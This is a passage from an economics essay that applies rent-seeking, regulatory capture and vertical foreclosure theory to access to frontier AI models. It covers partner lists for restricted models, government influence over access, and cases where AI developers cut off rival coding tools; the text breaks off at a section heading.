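The figures were low because the studies counted only the loss from sales that no longer took place. Suppose competing sellers charge $10 for a product and sell 100 units a day. A monopolist takes over and raises the price to $12, and sales fall to 90. The customers who stop buying lose about $10 in all, since the last ten units were worth between $10 and $12 to them. The customers who keep buying pay $180 more, but the monopolist receives that money, so economists had treated it as a transfer that made society no poorer and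 counted only the $10 as a loss.

Tullock objected that people will spend money to get the $180, and that the monopolist will spend money to keep it. Hillman and Long (2017), in *Rent Seeking*, explain the comparison with theft in Tullock's title. A theft only moves money from the victim to the thief, but many would-be thieves have already used time and effort on planning that produced nothing. Similarly, in Findlay and Wellisz's summary of Tullock's argument, the groups that would gain from a tariff and the groups that would lose both use up scarce resources fighting over it.

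Richard Posner's *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation* (1974), an early version of a 1975 article, turned this into a way to measure the loss. Posner assumed that firms keep spending until they can expect no profit from the contest, so the whole $180 counts as a cost. If ten firms have equal chances of winning a monopoly worth $1 million, each spends $100,000. The winner comes out $900,000 ahead and the nine losers together lose $900,000, though few people notice failed lobbying campaigns or applications.

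Using this method, Posner estimated that regulation that limited competition cost the United States about 1.7% of its output, compared with 0.6% for monopoly in manufacturing and mining. He considered these figures tentative, and they include some spending that wasn't entirely wasted. When regulators kept air fares high, for example, airlines competed by improving their service, which benefited passengers, though by less than the improvements cost.

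### Import licenses in India and Turkey

Anne Krueger named rent-seeking in *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974) and showed how the way a privilege is handed out affects what people waste competing for it. She studied import licenses, which many developing countries limited.

India gave factories licenses for materials in proportion to their capacity. A factory owner with idle machines could still profit from buying more, because they brought in more licenses. Elsewhere, officials divided licenses for consumer goods among all the wholesalers who applied. That attracted too many small wholesalers, each handling fewer goods than it efficiently could. Where officials decided case by case, businesses sent people to the capital or moved there, paid bribes, and hired officials' relatives or the officials themselves after they retired.

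Krueger argued that bribes are not just a harmless transfer, because they lead people to compete for the government jobs that attract them. If officials can earn a lot from bribes, more people will spend years getting the degrees those jobs require, or stay unemployed while they wait for an opening.

Krueger estimated that total rents from government controls in India were 14.6 billion rupees in 1964, or 7.3% of national income, and that import licenses accounted for about 70% of them. For Turkey in 1968, Krueger used a sample of imported goods that cost 1,443 million lira to land, including duties, and sold wholesale for 3,568 million. After allowing wholesalers a 50% markup for their own costs, Krueger attributed the remaining 1,404 million to the licenses. Extrapolating to all imports, Krueger put the value of the licenses at about 15% of Turkey's national product.

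These figures measure the value of the prizes, not what businesses spent to win them. Krueger inferred that businesses did spend to win them, reasoning that it would be surprising if nobody competed for prizes that large.

### Why an industry might want regulation

George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. An industry can ask the state for four things: cash, limits on new competitors, help against substitute products, and fixed prices.

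Stigler argued that most industries do better with limits on entry than with cash subsidies. New companies will join an industry to collect a subsidy, which shrinks each recipient's share unless the industry can find an acceptable way to limit who receives it. American oil refiners benefited from import quotas that cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. By Stigler's estimate, the refiners would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash if they hadn't had to share it with newcomers. Regulators could be very strict about entry. When Stigler wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not let in a single new long-distance carrier since its creation in 1938.

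Stigler thought small companies often have more influence in politics than in the market, so the largest companies don't always get their way. For example, the smallest refineries received import quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they used, while the largest received 3.8%. By contrast, Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House's unpublished AI framework has so far favored large companies.

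### Tullock's contest

Posner's assumption that contestants spend the whole value of the prize doesn't always hold. In 1980, Tullock published a model of how much they spend under different conditions. *The theory of contests*, Luis Corchón's survey of later work, derives the result in a general form. The simplest case works like a raffle in which each dollar buys one ticket.

Suppose *n* identical firms want a privilege worth *V*. A firm's chance of winning is its share of total spending, and nobody gets any money back. If a firm spends *x* and its rivals together spend *S*, its expected gain is:

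V × x/(x + S) − x

Each extra dollar improves the firm's chances by less than the one before. The firm should stop when another dollar would add exactly one dollar to its expected winnings. Differentiating the expression with respect to *x* gives that point:

V × S/(x + S)² = 1

Since the firms are identical, they all spend the same amount. The rivals' total *S* is therefore (n − 1)x, and everyone together spends nx. Substituting these gives V(n − 1)x/(n²x²) = 1, so each firm spends:

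x = V(n − 1)/n²

Multiplying by *n* gives total spending of V(n − 1)/n.

Suppose ten firms compete for a privilege worth $100 million, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of their total spending. Each spends $9 million, or $90 million in all, for a one-in-ten chance worth $10 million, so its expected gain is $1 million. No firm can do better by changing its spending alone. If one spent $10 million, its chance would rise to 10/91, worth $10.99 million, and its expected gain would fall to $0.99 million. Its expected gain would also be $0.99 million if it spent $8 million. All ten would be better off if each spent $1, because their chances would be the same, but then any one of them could almost guarantee a win by spending $1,000.

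| Number of rivals | Each spends | All spend | Expected gain for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $25 million | $50 million | $25 million |
| 5 | $16 million | $80 million | $4 million |
| 10 | $9 million | $90 million | $1 million |
| 50 | $1.96 million | $98 million | $0.04 million |

With many rivals, their total spending approaches the full value of the prize, as Posner assumed. The number of rivals depends on what they could earn elsewhere. If each firm could earn $1 million by putting the same people to productive work, an eleventh firm would have no reason to enter.

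The result also depends on how much spending affects the decision. In Corchón's general version, a firm's chance of winning depends on its spending raised to some power. A power of one gives the raffle. With a power of one half, doubling its spending helps a firm much less, and the ten firms spend $45 million instead of $90 million. With a power of zero, the gatekeeper in effect chooses at random, and nobody spends anything.

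Some firms may not compete at all. Suppose two large companies each value a privilege at $100 million and spend $25 million on it, while a start-up values it at $30 million. The start-up's first dollar would buy a one-in-50-million chance of winning, worth 60 cents, so the start-up is better off staying out. A gatekeeper who received no applications from small companies might wrongly conclude that they weren't interested.

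### What changes when there are many places

Tullock's contest has one winner. Dickson and colleagues note that this often describes real contests poorly, and it doesn't describe Project Glasswing, which started with about 50 organizations. The gatekeeper can also choose how many places to offer, and the value of a place may depend on that number.

Suppose ten security companies compete, and each one on a partner list gains $10 million for every competitor left out, because it can win some of that competitor's customers. These figures are invented to show how members' interests change as the list grows.

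| Places on the list | Value of each place | Value of all places |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90 million | $90 million |
| 3 | $70 million | $210 million |
| 5 | $50 million | $250 million |
| 6 | $40 million | $240 million |
| 9 | $10 million | $90 million |
| 10 | $0 | $0 |

Every member prefers a shorter list that still includes it. If the list has five members, a sixth would gain $40 million by joining, but the five would lose $10 million each, or $50 million together. Together they would pay more to keep the newcomer out than it would pay to get in. They might still fail to stop it, because each would prefer that the other four pay for the lobbying.

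Adding places doesn't necessarily reduce the waste. In this example, five places are together worth $250 million, so companies have more to compete for than if there were only one. The competition ends only when everyone who qualifies can get in. *Efficient Rents 2: Free Entry and Efficient Rent Seeking* adds that if a gatekeeper fixes the number of contestants, people will try to influence that number.

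A gatekeeper could collect much of the value of access by charging for it. Posner favored auctions for television licenses partly for this reason, since a winning bid goes to the public, while money spent on hearings is lost. Anthropic apparently charges vetted users no more than the public price, so they keep the value of their access, and applicants have more to compete for. Auctioning access to a model that is good at hacking would have a serious drawback, because the highest bidder might be the person who least should have it.

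The example also assumes that members compete with one another. A water company loses nothing when another finds flaws in its own systems, and it may gain if both use the same software. If the theory is right, security companies should resist a longer list more than water companies or hospitals do.

### The competition for partner status

The theory predicts that companies will lobby for access to models, spend money to look eligible, and defend the barrier once they have access. The public evidence is best on whether companies want access. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes membership of the trusted-partner program as possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". That is evidence of demand, but it doesn't show how much any company has spent on lobbying.

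Applicants may now have to persuade government officials as well as AI companies. According to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a repost of CNBC's report, Anthropic and OpenAI themselves used to choose who got access and often included major business customers, so a company could improve its chances by being a good customer. If officials also have a say, as CNBC's sources claim and the White House disputes, the company has reason to win them over too. Hillman and Long describe contests of this kind, in which outsiders first compete to become insiders and then compete for the privilege.

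Unpublished criteria probably lead applicants to spend more on influence. Of Krueger's three licensing systems, the one with case-by-case decisions by officials gave businesses the most reason to spend money this way. An applicant that doesn't know the rules can't tell which spending will help, so it may try everything, including hiring a former official.

Published criteria also lead firms to spend money on meeting them. A small security firm may need certified testers to get Anthropic's middle level of access. Some firms will pay for certificates they would otherwise have skipped, much as Indian factory owners bought machines to qualify for licenses. Unlike an idle machine, though, certification may improve a tester's work. Only the spending that exceeds the value of the improvement in security is wasted, and no public figures show how much that is.

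Posner noticed that a gatekeeper can reduce spending on the competition for a privilege by using criteria that money can't buy. His examples were labor unions that admitted only white workers, members' sons, or people who had served a seven-year apprenticeship. Two of those rules are plainly unjust, so reducing the spending doesn't necessarily make the competition fair. Anthropic's requirement that some applicants have a business registration at least a year old is a milder rule of this kind. A company can't meet it sooner by spending more, but the rule also excludes a capable firm that opened last month.

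There is little sign so far that partners have tried to keep others out. Anthropic has widened access several times, and no public report describes an early partner objecting. Partners may have objected in private, or they may have had no reason to object if they mainly wanted to repair their own software. Security vendors such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks would have the strongest motive to object.

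### What lobbying records can show

American companies that lobby the federal government must report their lobbying spending every quarter, so these reports seem a good way to test the theory. Project Glasswing began in April 2026, so spending that year can be compared with spending in 2025, before there were partner lists.

A rise in total spending between the two years would still prove little. The reports list the issues a company raised and the agencies it contacted, but they give only total spending, not the amount for each issue. AI companies had many other issues to lobby on in 2026, including chip exports, the suspension of Fable 5 and several bills in Congress. A large bank seeking early access to a model would include its lobbying on banking rules in the same total.

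Lobbying records omit some of the most relevant activity. When Anthropic chose the partners, an executive who asked it for a place was making a business request, which nobody has to report to the government. Obtaining certificates and hiring compliance staff don't count as lobbying either. A more useful test would count the companies that began listing early access to AI models as a lobbying issue after June 2026, when the government started to influence who received access, and identify the agencies they contacted.

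Economists have had trouble measuring rent-seeking since the theory began. Hillman and Long write that outsiders generally can't observe what people spend in these contests, and that winners tend to credit their success to their own ability. Tullock came to think that people did less rent-seeking than the theory predicted from the size of the rents. One suggested reason was that politicians in a democracy can't openly hand out favors, so they have to use indirect and inefficient means.

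The missing evidence on model access is mostly about rejected applicants. A list of them, with the reasons for each rejection, would show whether money or connections made a difference. Estimates of what applicants spent would show whether they came close to the 90% in Tullock's example. Without this evidence, we can use the formula to calculate what companies would spend if the gatekeeper's decision worked like a raffle, but we can't tell whether it does work that way.

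### Safety rules as a moat

Rent-seeking theory also applies to the companies that build the models. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that create an anticompetitive "moat", meaning anything that protects established companies from new competitors, as the law firm Baker Botts reported in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). *The political economy of artificial intelligence*, from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, suggests that when lawmakers who lack expertise ask the leading companies for advice, the result can be "well-meaning guardrails that double as moats".

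A fixed cost is enough to give large developers an advantage over smaller ones. Suppose every new model needs a $5 million review. That is 0.05% of annual revenue for a developer that earns $10 billion a year, and 25% for one that earns $20 million. The large developer might support the review even if it thought the review was useless, because the smaller one would struggle to pay.

The companies' behavior in 2026 fits this account only in part. Several of the largest developers and cloud companies are drafting the scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is, and large companies saw the White House framework when most others didn't. But Anthropic disputed the order that suspended Fable 5, and OpenAI said it disliked the limits on GPT-5.6. Neither company seems to have obtained those restrictions for its own benefit, which is what Stigler meant by an industry acquiring regulation.

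ProMarket (2021) argues that Stigler's theory poorly explains why regulations are introduced, because industries have often opposed them. The theory better explains what happens later, when an industry that fought a rule may adapt to it and then find that it keeps competitors out.

The September accord, in which six large companies agreed to internal controls and outside audits, could eventually protect those companies from new competitors. According to Baker Botts, the commitments don't appear to apply to the wider industry, so for now they burden the large companies and not their smaller rivals. But if Congress later required the same audits of every developer, the six would already have paid to set them up, while new companies would face the cost all at once.

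Ferguson's alternative is to enforce existing law against companies that cause harm. The FTC has opened an investigation into several leading AI companies, and Ferguson is a vice chair of the White House task force considering how liability laws apply to AI. Liability lets companies enter the market without permission, so it protects incumbents less. But it applies mostly after the damage is done, and a small developer may be unable to pay for the damage from a large cyberattack that its model made possible.

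A rule that helps established companies isn't necessarily a bad rule. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) describes the economist Sam Peltzman's example of drug approval. Large companies can afford to prove that a drug is safe and effective far more easily than small ones, but the requirement may still protect patients. The banking reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, and the cost of the reforms led many smaller banks to leave the business.

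Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, make a similar criticism of Stigler's evidence. Stigler found that states with longer average rail journeys allowed heavier trucks on their roads. He took this as a sign of the railroads' influence, since trucks competed with trains mainly over short distances. But those states may have had fewer people, so that trains had farther to go and heavy trucks endangered fewer people. Stigler assumed, without showing it, that a rule that served an industry must work against the public.

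To judge an AI safety rule, it helps to ask not only who gains but also whether a version that was cheaper for new companies would prevent as much harm. If a shared public testing service could find the same dangers as a $5 million private review, the extra cost would protect only the incumbents. The June executive order does better on this test than a rule covering every developer, because it exempts models with weak hacking ability. However, the threshold is classified, so small developers can't see it.

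### Whether digital income is rent at all

All of this theory assumes there is a rent to compete for. Some writers on the left argue that rent has become the main source of income in the digital economy. In *Technoféodalisme* (2020), the French economist Cédric Durand compares large technology companies to feudal lords, because people and businesses depend on data and services they can't easily leave, and the owners profit more from that dependence than from producing anything. Yanis Varoufakis, a former Greek finance minister, argues in *Technofeudalism* (2023) that this system has already replaced capitalism. One of his examples is the commission app developers pay Apple on App Store sales in order to reach iPhone users.

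The technology critic Evgeny Morozov rejects the comparison with feudalism in *Critique of Techno-Feudal Reason* (2022). He argues that companies such as Google are ordinary capitalists because they spend heavily on machines and engineers, produce services and compete with one another, which feudal lords had little need to do. He adds that their use of power does not show that capitalism has ended, since capitalists have always relied on force and political privilege as well as markets.

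The AI industry provides evidence for both sides. *Korinek & Vipra — Concentrating Intelligence* describes the market in September 2024. Fourteen companies had matched the original GPT-4 within a year of its release, and the leading developers' prices barely seemed to cover the cost of running their models. That looks like fierce competition, as Morozov would expect. But Nvidia had 92% of the GPU market, and every developer that needed GPUs had to pay its prices. Part of Nvidia's income may still be a return on designing a product that others have struggled to match, or the result of a temporary shortage.

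Morozov argues that these companies' heavy investment shows they earn their money by producing things. But a company can invest a great deal and still earn more than it needed to justify the investment. In Posner's theory, companies that expect a monopoly will spend its future profits on trying to win it, so large losses today are compatible with large rents later. Korinek and Vipra describe a similar pattern among earlier digital platforms, where many companies lost money in the hope of monopoly profits, most failed, and the survivors earned those profits. If the same happens in AI, the prices that surviving developers charge after their rivals have gone will be better evidence of rent than 2024 prices.

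## When a supplier competes with its own customers

Anthropic sells companies that make coding tools access to its models, and since February 2025 it has also sold its own coding tool, Claude Code. OpenAI has one called Codex. Many of their customers are therefore also their competitors. Either developer could take business from these customers by slowing their service, withholding a new model or refusing to supply them.

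Vertical foreclosure is economists' term for a supplier weakening a competitor by denying or degrading an input that the competitor needs. It is "vertical" because the supplier works at one link of a supply chain and competes at the next. It differs from rent-seeking, in which others spend money to win a privilege from a gatekeeper, because the gatekeeper uses the privilege to help its own business.

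### Raising a rival's costs

*The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) traces the theory to papers that the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman published in 1983 and 1987. They showed that a company can profit from raising its rivals' costs even if the rivals stay in business.

Suppose two coding tools each cost $20 a month, and the company that owns one of them supplies the model for both. The company then starts charging its rival $5 more per user. If the rival raises its price to $25, the company can raise its own to $23 and still gain customers. Giving the rival worse service has a similar effect, because the rival has to pay for a workaround or lose users.

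This is cheaper than predatory pricing, in which a company sells below cost until its competitor gives up. A large company usually loses more money that way than its smaller target, because it sells more.

### The Chicago objection

Economists and lawyers associated with the University of Chicago, including Robert Bork and Richard Posner, doubted that a monopolist would gain from excluding its customers. Suppose one developer has the only model good enough for some task, and running it costs $30 per user. Any company can build an app around the model for another $20 per user, and users will pay $100 for the app.

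The developer can charge app makers $80 per user, which leaves them just enough to cover their costs, and earn $50. If it refuses to supply them and sells the app itself, it earns the same $50, which is the $100 price minus its own $30 cost and the $20 cost of the app. If one app maker can do its part for $10, the developer can charge that company $90 and earn $60, so excluding it would cost the developer $10 per user. There is only one monopoly profit, and the developer can collect all of it through the price of the model.

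The objection fails if the developer can't charge the full $80. If a regulator or a long contract held the fee at $50, the developer would earn $20 on each user of another company's app and $50 on each user of its own. It would then gain $30 for each user who switched to its app.

App makers may also refuse to pay $80. An app maker that agreed would lose money if the developer later offered the model to a competitor for $60, and the developer would be tempted to do so once it had the first contract. The developer avoids undercutting its own price by keeping the app business to itself.

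Exclusion can also protect the developer's future sales of the model. An app maker with many users may earn enough money and collect enough data to help build a competing model. The maker of the coding tool Cursor, for example, released Grok 4.5 with SpaceXAI in July 2026. A developer might give up some profit today to prevent a customer from becoming a competitor.

Finally, the Chicago argument assumes a single supplier, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell strong models. Competition makes foreclosure harder but doesn't rule it out. Besanson cites a 1990 paper in which Ordover, Saloner and Salop found that foreclosure can be profitable even when the input isn't essential. If one of three suppliers stops selling to an app maker, the other two face less competition and may charge the app maker more.

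### A model of service quality

Besanson's working paper applies these ideas to inference. In it, one developer sells API access to several identical app makers and also runs its own app. The developer first sets its API price and each app's quality of service, which covers speed, reliability, features and how much text the model can take in at once. The app makers see these terms and decide whether to enter the market. The developer and the app makers that enter then invest in improving their apps, set their prices and compete. Customers weigh quality against price but also have personal tastes, so a slightly worse app keeps some of its users.

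The developer's own app gets better service than its rivals when:

α · m · s_U · [(1 − s_U) + s] > p · ρ · η / q

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| α | Share of an app's quality that comes from the model's service; the rest comes from the app maker's own work | 0.6 |
| m | Developer's profit margin on its own app | 1.43 |
| s_U | Market share of the developer's app | 0.3 |
| s | Market share of each rival app | 0.1 |
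| p | What each rival pays for the API | 0.2 |
| ρ | Probability that a rival enters the market | 0.8 |
| η | Percentage change in ρ when service quality changes by 1% | 0.5 or 1.5 |
| q | Quality of the rivals' service, from 0 to 1 | 0.7 |

The left side is the developer's gain in its own app business. If its app improves by one unit, its market share rises by s_U(1 − s_U). If one rival's app gets worse by one unit, the developer's share rises by s_U · s. The formula multiplies both effects by α, because only that part of an app's quality comes from the model's service, and by the margin m.

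The right side is the expected API income from one more unit of service quality, which raises the probability that a rival enters by ρη/q. Each rival that enters pays p.

In the example, the left side is 0.6 × 1.43 × 0.3 × 0.8, or about 0.21. If η is 0.5, a 10% cut in quality reduces the probability of entry by only about 5%. The right side is then 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 / 0.7, or about 0.11, so the developer favors its own app. If η is 1.5, the same cut reduces the probability by about 15%, and the right side rises to about 0.34. The developer then has no incentive to favor its own app, because it would lose more in API income than it gained. The two sides are equal when η is about 0.9.

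Besanson's η combines the cases in which a rival app maker closes, moves to another supplier or sends only some of its requests elsewhere. The developer loses income in each case, so easy switching protects app makers even if few of them switch. A higher API price also protects them, because the developer then loses more income for each customer that leaves.

A developer can create a gap in quality by improving its own app, without making anyone's service worse. In the example, that improvement accounts for 0.18 of the 0.21 on the left, and weakening a rival's app accounts for the other 0.03.

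How much this matters also depends on how quickly better service becomes more expensive, which Besanson calls γ. If the developer now chooses q, γ is 0.2, η is 0.5 and the other values stay the same, it picks a quality of 0.90 for its own app and 0.57 for its rivals. If it ignored the effect of rivals on its own app's sales, it would give them 0.63. The wish to weaken competitors therefore explains only 0.06 of the 0.33 gap. The rest exists because good service earns the developer more through its own app than through API fees.

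### Waiting until customers depend on the model

Besanson also describes a developer that treats app makers well at first and worsens their service once they depend on it. Suppose an app maker earns $10 million a year with its current supplier. It could earn $8 million with another but would have to spend $3 million to switch. The current supplier can worsen its service until the app maker's profit falls to about $5 million without giving it a reason to leave that year.

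This is hard to detect from outside. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, developers complained that the previous version had gotten worse, and some suspected that Anthropic had moved chips to Mythos. Anthropic denied deliberately doing this. Besanson notes that a capacity shortage or a change in users' tasks could have produced the same complaints.

A better test would be to send identical prompts through a developer's own app and its API at the same time of day, then compare delays and error rates over several months. Even this test would be imperfect, because the developer's app may include hidden instructions, stored answers or extra tools. As of April 2026, Besanson had found no public evidence that Anthropic gave Claude Code preferential treatment over other coding tools.

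### Withholding the best model

A developer can also give every customer equally good service but keep its strongest model from some of them. Besanson measures this with two numbers. The tier gap, τ, is the difference in ability between the withheld model and the public one, divided by the ability of the withheld model. If the withheld model scores 80 on a test and the public one 60, τ is 20/80, or 0.25. Exclusivity, κ, is the fraction of paying customers who can't use the withheld model.

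In the model, the developer gains more from exclusion as either number rises, as long as the other is above zero. The developer gains nothing from exclusion if everyone can use the best AI model, or if that model is no better than the public one. For Project Glasswing in April 2026, Besanson estimated τ at 0.25 to 0.40 for cybersecurity and κ at 0.95.

This part of the paper is weaker than the part on service quality. The proof includes the business that the developer gains by excluding a customer, but omits the fees that the customer would have paid for the stronger model. The Chicago objection is about those lost fees. The proof also treats excluded customers as competitors, although a hospital that can't use Mythos doesn't compete with Anthropic.

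Besanson expects the income from withholding a model to last until the developer releases it. But that income could shrink sooner if another developer offered a comparable model, as OpenAI reportedly did with GPT-5.5-Cyber. The tier gap, τ, can also be very small outside the restricted field. It was about 0.01 on the scientific benchmark where Mythos barely outscored Fable.

The paper allows an exception for safety, because restricting a dangerous model may prevent more harm than the loss of competition causes. Besanson thought Glasswing qualified, partly because Anthropic had included direct competitors such as Google and Microsoft.

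### How far to trust the numbers

*The Inference Bottleneck* is a working paper that uses a stylized model with one supplier and assumed parameters. Besanson set several of the parameters by judgment, including α and η, and had no direct measurements of the quality gap at any company. Because the model has only one supplier, it can't show how Anthropic would respond if OpenAI improved its service to coding tools. Besanson acknowledges these limits and describes the results for individual companies as a comparison of risks rather than estimates.

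Those results still look more precise than they should. Besanson gives Google the largest quality gap, 0.27, followed by OpenAI at 0.20 and Anthropic's consumer business at about 0.02. But Google's figure can't come from the published formula and inputs. The formula sets the quality of a developer's own service at α · m · s_U(1 − s_U)/γ. With Besanson's values for Google, that quality is at most 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.08, and the gap can't be larger. The ranking therefore depends on Besanson's judgment about the companies. The trade-off between app profits and API income doesn't depend on these figures.

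### Three refusals

Anthropic and OpenAI have each announced that they would stop supplying a company connected to a competing developer.

| | Windsurf, 2025 | OpenAI, 2025 | Cursor, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Stated reason | A reported purchase by OpenAI, and limited compute | Breach of Anthropic's terms | Earlier breaches by Elon Musk's companies |
| Alternatives | Gemini, or Claude through users' own API keys | OpenAI's own models | Claude, Gemini and Grok, or OpenAI's models through users' own API keys |
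| Outcome | Windsurf lost most of its direct access to Claude | OpenAI lost general access but could still run comparisons and safety tests | The cutoff never took effect |

Windsurf made a coding tool that let users choose among models. In April 2025, OpenAI reportedly agreed to buy the company for $3 billion. When Claude 4 came out the next month, the coding tools Cursor, Devin and GitHub Copilot had direct access from the start, but Windsurf didn't, according to Tech.az's *Anthropic has limited direct access to Claude AI models*. In June, Anthropic withdrew the capacity it had been supplying to Windsurf for Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

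Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan confirmed that OpenAI's reported purchase of Windsurf was the main reason Anthropic cut Windsurf's access to Claude. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) quotes him as saying, "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI." Kaplan also mentioned limited compute. Van Klinken (2025) pointed out in *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic (update)* that nobody had confirmed the purchase and that, as far as the public knew, Windsurf was still independent.

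Windsurf cut its price for Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter and removed direct access to the affected Claude models for free and trial users, according to Neowin's *Anthropic cuts off Windsurf's Claude 3.x access*. Users could still connect Claude 4 with their own API keys, but this was more expensive and complicated. The American Bazaar describes a start-up founder who switched to Cursor to use Claude 4 more easily. The reason Kaplan had given no longer applied after July, when OpenAI's purchase fell through and Cognition, the maker of Devin, bought Windsurf instead.

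Around the end of that month, a few days before OpenAI released GPT-5, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's own access to Claude. OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools to compare Claude with its own models on coding, writing and safety. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reported that Anthropic said OpenAI's technical staff had also used Claude Code before the launch, and called this a direct violation of its terms, which forbid customers to use Claude to build a competing product. OpenAI called its testing "industry standard" and the decision disappointing. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*.

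The dispute over Cursor began after SpaceX, which had absorbed Musk's company xAI, bought the tool for $60 billion in a deal that closed on August 14, 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it would end its contract on November 12 and would not supply new models, including Astra, in the meantime. OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms. It claimed that after Musk bought Twitter, Twitter broke a contract with OpenAI, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. According to Benzinga, Musk's testimony was about distillation.

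Cursor had other models to offer, and Euronext reported that within hours Anthropic said it planned to add compute for Claude in Cursor. On November 12, OpenAI extended access instead of ending it. On December 2, the companies announced a new agreement covering the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, for the tool SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build. Even if the cutoff had gone ahead, developers could have kept using OpenAI's models through their own API keys, according to *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026).

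### How easily customers can switch

Coding tools can replace a model more easily than many other businesses can. Their users often choose from a menu of models, so a tool that loses one can promote another the same day. Users can also buy access directly from the model's developer and connect it to the tool with an API key, but they then pay the developer's standard price on top of any subscription to the tool.

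Other software may depend on one model less visibly. A company may have written its prompts around the model's behavior or paid for a fine-tuned version that it can't take elsewhere. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) argues that closed models lock developers in, and reports that hundreds of applications faced costly migrations when OpenAI changed how they connected to GPT-3.5. It also cites research that closed models account for about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue, although open ones are often cheaper. Those shares are weak evidence of lock-in, because customers may prefer the closed models, which were still a few months ahead.

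Besanson points out that businesses increasingly use software that can send the same request to any of several suppliers. This makes switching easier and raises η, especially for simple tasks. No public figures show how large η is for coding tools or any other kind of app.

European law helps with only some of these problems. Since September 2025, cloud customers in the EU have been able to switch providers on two months' notice and move their data within 30 days. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) points out that these rules protect customers who want to leave a supplier, but not those whose supplier stops serving them. It is also unclear whether the rules treat API access to a model as a cloud service.

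### Foreclosure, contracts and copying

The Windsurf case comes closest to foreclosure. Anthropic said openly that it didn't want to supply a competitor, and it didn't publicly accuse Windsurf of breaking any rule. But its target seems to have been OpenAI rather than competing coding tools in general, since it gave Claude 4 at launch to Cursor, Devin and GitHub Copilot, which also competed with Claude Code.

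The refusal probably cost Anthropic little. The founder who left Windsurf kept paying for Claude, but through Cursor. Besanson's formula counts a lost app maker as lost API income, but a developer keeps much of that income if users switch to another tool that runs its model. A compute shortage lowers the cost further, because the developer can sell the same chip time to someone else.

A company short of chips might drop a customer that is about to leave, even if it has no wish to harm a competitor. OpenAI would probably have moved Windsurf's users to its own models after the purchase, and Kaplan said Anthropic wanted lasting partnerships. However, the shortage doesn't explain why Anthropic acted before anyone had confirmed the purchase.

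Anthropic's dispute with OpenAI was formally about a contract, but Anthropic wrote the terms. They ban customers from building competing products, which limits competition even when there is no copying to prevent. Engineers who use Claude Code to write software for their own model aren't necessarily training that model on Claude's outputs, and Anthropic's public statement didn't accuse OpenAI of distillation. The ban did little damage in this case because OpenAI had strong models of its own and Anthropic still allowed comparisons.

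Fear of copying is most convincing in the Cursor case. Musk had admitted under oath that xAI distilled OpenAI's models, and the December agreement includes stronger protections for the models and their outputs, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). But the planned cutoff would not have fully protected against copying, because developers with their own API keys would still have received OpenAI's answers inside software that SpaceX owned.

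In *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), the consultancy IDC read the announcement as a move to strengthen Codex and wrote that access to models had become "a competitive instrument". OpenAI stood to gain if Cursor's users moved to Codex. But it had worked with Cursor for nearly four years and gave notice only after the change of owner. If OpenAI had mainly wanted to weaken a competing tool, it would have had little reason to extend the deadline and then supply its strongest models.

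The contract suggests a simpler explanation. OpenAI had only a limited time after the purchase to cancel, so giving notice in August preserved its option to leave and strengthened its position in negotiating new terms. The agreement's financial terms are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI also obtained a better price. OpenAI had its own financial reasons to settle. It spent $1.60 for every dollar of revenue in 2025, according to Fortune (2026), and Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays speculation that it wanted more revenue before a stock market listing.

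In all three cases, the customer was a competing developer or a company that such a developer had bought or reportedly planned to buy. None shows a developer cutting off an independent app maker just because its product was successful. But the cases give app makers a reason to be careful about selling to a model developer, because they may then lose access to models from the buyer's competitors. If such refusals became common, each coding tool would increasingly depend on its owner's model.

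Developers that need something from each other may have too much to lose by refusing each other service. In January 2026, Anthropic barred xAI's developers from using Claude, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*. By May, Anthropic was renting data center capacity from SpaceX. That August, it promised more compute for Claude in Cursor, a product owned by SpaceX, one of its largest suppliers.

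## Privileged access as a way to hold a coalition together

By August 2026, Anthropic needed Elon Musk's data centers and Musk needed Claude for his coding tool, so both had a reason to stay on good terms. The economists Douglass North and John Wallis and the political scientist Barry Weingast used a similar idea in *Violence and Social Orders* (2009) to explain how most societies in history have limited violence. In these societies, which they call limited-access orders, the most powerful groups form a coalition, reserve valuable opportunities for themselves and share the resulting rents. Kling's *North, Weingast, and Wallis* compares the government of such a society to a crime syndicate that takes in any group capable of organized violence.

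Unlike rent-seeking theory, which is about what people spend to win a privilege, this theory is about what the grantor gets in return, and that may be support rather than money. Applied to AI, it suggests that a government could reward its allies with early access to a model and punish its critics by withholding access.

### How rents keep the peace

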